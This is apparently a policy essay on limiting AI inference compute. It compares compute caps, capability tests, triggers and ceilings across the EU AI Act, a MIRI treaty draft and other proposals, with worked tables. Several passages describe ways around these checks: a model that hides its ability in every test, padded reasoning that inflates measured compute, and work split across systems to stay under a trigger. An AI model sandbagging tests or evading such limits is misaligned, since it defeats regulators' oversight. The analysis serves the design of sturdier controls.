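A rival government can look for a large stock of chips, but a system's ability has no outward sign. To test it, inspectors would need to run the rival's model, and the rival could give them one weaker than its best. If Anthropic withheld evidence from readers in its own country to keep it from competitors, the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors test their leading models.

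*Keep the Future Human* describes attested training, a chip security measure in which the hardware produces a cryptographic proof that a developer made a model with particular code, data and compute. Inspectors could use the proof to confirm that the model they tested came from the declared training run. They would still have to track the chips to know that no other model was running somewhere else.

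Companies could also publish their models' perplexity, a simple measure that does not reveal their methods. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has shown how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Measuring it requires no human timings or agent software, and the model has no test environment to exploit. But predicting text is very different from doing a week of research, and a developer that wants to appear to be progressing slowly can report the figure for an older model.

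## Combining compute limits with capability tests

Inspectors can count chips in advance but can test a system only once it exists, so a regulator may want both compute limits and capability tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that compute and capability thresholds "are not substitutes for each other", because each has its own function in regulation. A law that uses both has to specify whether a system that crosses the compute threshold is prohibited, examined, or presumed dangerous until the developer shows otherwise.

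### What happens when a system crosses the figure

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes compute caps that developers may not exceed, whatever their safety case or test results. The ban on the top tier, RT-4, lasts until governments agree to lift the cap. Exceeding either the training or the inference cap is presumably enough to trigger the ban, because the chapter that proposes the caps doesn't require a model to be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence as well. However, the table of tiers applies the ban to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only models that already have those strengths.

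An inspector can apply a compute ceiling after one measurement, but nobody can adjust it for a particular case. A harmless weather model running at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be illegal, while a group of hacking agents running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would be legal.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter because, like Aguirre, they consider it a crude proxy for risk. Crossing a threshold should therefore trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and evaluating the model. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could apply from the start, but developers could drop them if the tests showed no danger.

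Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide which cases need closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment. The EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Most of Heim and Koessler's reasons for choosing compute also apply to inference. Developers can estimate inference compute in advance, cloud companies can confirm it without seeing the model, and an operator who cuts it loses AI workers in proportion. The main difference is that training compute hardly changes once training is over, whereas an operator can double the speed of a running system in an afternoon by renting more chips. A filter for inference therefore has to be based on either continuous monitoring or the hardware an operator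 could use. The revoked US executive order included a hardware rule like this, requiring reports on clusters above a certain number of operations per second.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes any model at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 51(2) presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

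Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users. The threshold therefore determines only whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. It does not account for inference, so a provider has the same duties whether it runs one copy of the model or a million. The Act's closest measure of inference is the number of users, which nobody knows before release.

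### How the MIRI agreement treats inference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that uses compute in all three ways, but only for training. The treaty's premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². The treaty would presume that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. They would prefer to limit capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before training it.

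The agreement contains no inference cap. Operators may run any number of copies of existing models, as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are not training new models. The agreement's technical body may limit chips' FLOP/s, but only to help inspectors tell permitted inference from training and other prohibited work. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They also wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer.

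Scher and colleagues qualify that judgement in the version published in 2026 conference proceedings, saying that governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means, once a model existed that could cause a catastrophe by running or could substantially automate AI development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) likewise said that allowing inference works for a world in which nobody has trained a dangerous model. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress suggests that the condition about automating AI development is at least close to being met.

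The treaty restricts hardware, which also affects inference. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly by working backwards from the training limits, since 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The earlier draft set the threshold at 8. Scher and colleagues measure a chip's capacity as its operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that runs four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16 bits scores the same in either format. An inference cap on peak compute could use the same measure.

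Capability tests have a different role here than in the EU. The technical body tests models trained within the limits and uses the results to decide whether to change the limits, so a worrying result can lead to tighter limits for everyone. Its director-general may change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Scher and colleagues say requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also lets either government block a lasting reduction.

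The drafters also want to stop the efficiency growth that makes reductions necessary, by prohibiting research into better AI algorithms, including those for inference. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for training falls 3× a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls equally fast. At that rate, the 16 H100s would shrink to less than one in three years. A successful research ban would hold inference compute per worker steady, so the cap would not need yearly cuts. But they concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and a single breakthrough could do a lot of damage. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced training compute 7.2-fold by itself. A similar gain in inference would reduce a 43-fold margin to about 6-fold.

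*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would limit computing speed by requiring operators to have a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibiting them from exceeding 10¹⁹. Aguirre's cap is also 100 times his reporting threshold, and the MIRI treaty would ban training above 100 times its monitoring threshold.

### Four designs compared

The table below compares four designs, using a danger line of 10,000 workers. It assumes a worker needs 2.9 × 10¹⁴, 1.7 × 10¹³ or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s today, the highest, median and lowest values of compute per worker from Epoch AI's interval. It also shows the results after three years if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

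The first design is Aguirre's fixed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The second is the cautious cap for 10,000 workers, rounded to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The third divides that cautious cap by three every year, to match the central estimate of efficiency growth. The fourth lets an operator run a system without approval up to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and above that requires the operator to pass a test showing that the system does the work of no more than 10,000 people.

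For the three caps, the number of workers is the cap in force divided by compute per worker. After three years, compute per worker has fallen by 6³ = 216, so an unchanged cap allows 216 times as many workers. The falling cap is 3³ = 27 times lower by then, so it allows 216 ÷ 27 = 8 times as many. With a trigger and a test, an operator can stay under the trigger or pass the test, so

largest legal system = the larger of (trigger ÷ compute per worker) and 10,000

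| Design | When | Cap or trigger (FLOP/s) | Workers at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | Workers at 1.7 × 10¹³ | Workers at 4 × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Now | 10²⁰ | 340,000 | 6 million | 250 million |
| Fixed cap | After 3 years | 10²⁰ | 74 million | 1.3 billion | 54 billion |
| Cautious cap | Now | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 | 235 | 10,000 |
| Cautious cap | After 3 years | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3,000 | 51,000 | 2.2 million |
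| Cautious cap, cut 3× a year | Now | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 | 235 | 10,000 |
| Cautious cap, cut 3× a year | After 3 years | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 110 | 1,900 | 80,000 |
| Trigger and test | Now | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trigger and test | After 3 years | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | 51,000 | 2.2 million |

The fixed cap is at least 34 times too high from the start. The cautious cap holds today but fails within three years unless workers are at the expensive end. Cutting it threefold a year still leaves it eight times too high in the cheapest case. A sixfold annual cut would keep the number of workers constant, but it would lower the cap to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about an eighteenth of a high-end gaming card's rated speed.

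The test restores most of the capacity that operators lose under the cautious cap. If the median estimate of compute per worker is right, a company may run 10,000 workers instead of 235. If workers need much more compute than that, it may run 10,000 instead of 14.

The trigger still weakens over time, because untested systems below it become more powerful. But lowering it every year is much less restrictive than lowering a cap, since smaller systems then need a test but may still run. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency grows. If defences against AI-enabled attacks improve, for example, a slower decline might be enough. They also mention thresholds that move automatically with the most compute-intensive model. Such a threshold would be a poor inference trigger, because it would rise whenever the industry built a larger system.

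A trigger that starts too high misses large systems from the outset. If each AI worker needs little compute, the licensing level in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's reporting threshold would each leave systems of 250,000 or more workers untested. Setting the trigger at the cautious anchor avoids this but would require testing a great many systems. If the world's roughly 20 million AI chips ran in systems of 100, there would be 200,000 systems to test. Timing people on 10,000 one-hour tasks might cost half a million dollars, and at that price testing each system separately would cost 100 billion dollars.

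### Presuming that workers are cheap

An agency could avoid most of that cost by testing models instead of systems. It would measure how much compute a model needs to do an hour of human work, and the result would apply to every system that runs the model. The law would then work much like the EU's presumption. Every worker would count as needing only 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s until a developer showed that its model needed more. For a model that has been through the test,

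cap = danger line × measured compute per worker ÷ margin for test error

Suppose the agency measures 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker and allows for the possibility that human task times are wrong by a factor of 2.3.

10,000 × 1.7 × 10¹³ ÷ 2.3 = 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This cap is about 18 times the one for an untested model. It allows about 4,300 workers if the measurement is exact, and 10,000 if the measurement is off by the full margin in the direction that allows more workers.

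This approach would reward developers for looking inefficient. A model that pads its reasoning with ten times as many tokens seems to need ten times as much compute, so its operator would get a cap ten times higher. The operator could then remove the padding and run ten times as many workers as the cap was meant to allow. The agency should therefore run the test itself, with the best software it can find, and base the cap on the lowest compute per worker it achieves.

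The result would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on important tests. If a tested model's efficiency grew 6× a year, the gains would use up the 2.3-fold margin in less than six months. A single model probably improves more slowly than the industry as a whole, but a permission lasting several years would still be risky.

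### When a system wrongly passes

Even an imperfect test can justify a much higher limit. For a system at a given speed,

risk = chance that it is over the danger line × chance that the test misses this

Under the cautious cap, the regulator accepts a 1 in 20 chance that a system at the cap has more than 10,000 worker equivalents. Under the cap based on the median, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, that chance is one half, but the permitted speed is 43 times higher. If a capability test misses one oversized system in ten, the chance that a system at this higher cap is oversized and still approved is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent, the same as under the cautious cap. The risk among approved systems is higher, because the 5 percent is a share of all systems tested, including those rejected. If the test passes every system that is not oversized, 1 approved system in 11 is oversized.

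This calculation fails if the test is more likely to miss the systems that matter. A model that hides its ability might do so in every test, and then the risk at the median cap is 50 percent. Repeated attempts also make an unsafe system more likely to pass. If a test misses one oversized system in ten and the misses are independent, an operator allowed five attempts has a 41 percent chance of getting such a system through. The law should let a failure stand until the operator has changed something that plausibly makes the system less capable.

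A wrongly approved system has no size limit under the trigger and test alone. Adding a hard ceiling fixes this at little cost. A sensible level is the compute that 10,000 workers would need at the expensive end of the estimates:

10,000 × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ = 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The ceiling would stop an operator from reaching the danger line only if each worker needed more compute than this, which has a 1 in 20 chance under Epoch AI's interval. If a test fails completely, the ceiling limits the system to about 170,000 workers at the median estimate of compute per worker and 7 million at the low end.

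This design sets the trigger at the low end of the estimates of compute per worker and the ceiling at the high end, and regulators test anything in between. The two ends differ by a factor of 725, so the hundredfold gap between trigger and ceiling in the existing proposals is too narrow to cover the uncertainty. The ceiling also has to fall as efficiency improves.

### Splitting work below the trigger

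An operator might also avoid the test by dividing the work. At the median estimate, 10,000 workers need 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so an operator could split them among 43 separate systems of up to 235 workers each and keep every system below a trigger of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Under Aguirre's definition of a system, this arrangement might be legal if 43 managers each rewrote their part of the plan.

The MIRI treaty has several rules against dividing hardware. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips in different machines with more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". Owners may not rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The bandwidth rule would catch most distributed training but not a group of agents spread across sites. If 10,000 agents each wrote 8 tokens a second and sent all of their output to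 the others' sites, they would need roughly 2.6 megabits per second, about one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Only the clause about working together could cover them, and inspectors could apply it only if they knew what the chips were doing.

A regulator can reduce the problem by using a broad count for the trigger and a narrow one for the ceiling. For the trigger, it could add up all the inference compute that a company controls, whether or not the systems communicate. This would cover an ordinary chat service with many unconnected customers, but the company would only have to report its systems and put its models through a test. For the ceiling, where the consequence is a ban, the regulator would count only connected computation. This follows Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should carry light duties. This approach would not catch several companies that divided the work,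 or a group that hid its chips.

### Who must prove what before a limit rises

Proposals differ on what evidence should allow a higher limit. Keep the Future Human suggests a standard at "the level of provable safety guarantees". Nobody can give such a mathematical guarantee for a large neural network today, so in practice the limit could only fall. Scher and colleagues ask for conditions that humans might eventually meet, including a research field that has solved AI control problems for years, established agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Heim and Koessler expect their threshold to rise as people learn which models pose little risk, and they don't require a developer to prove anything first.

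These standards suit different claims. A developer who says its workers need more compute than the law presumes is making a claim about efficiency, which a test can settle in weeks. Raising that developer's compute cap would still permit only 10,000 workers. A developer who wants to run 100,000 workers is claiming that a larger workforce is safe, which an efficiency test can't show. The argument for a high standard of proof, that a mistake may be irreversible, applies to the larger workforce. If the law required that standard for both claims, it would hold every company to the presumed figure even when measurements showed that it was too strict.

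Under a presumption, the developer has to prove both claims, but someone else has to check them. Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without fault. A developer can avoid it by submitting a safety case to an agency or an auditor the agency has accredited. It can also avoid it by supplying credible estimates of its training compute and maximum inference rate that show its compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The highest threshold this allows, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would exempt a system equivalent to 590,000 workers at the median estimate, based only on those two figures.

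The burden of proof should apply to the number of AI workers, not to the FLOP/s cap. If the cap stayed fixed, efficiency gains would let the workforce grow without anyone showing that the larger number is safe. This is another reason for the cap to fall by default. An operator who thinks a reduction is too large could ask for a capability test.
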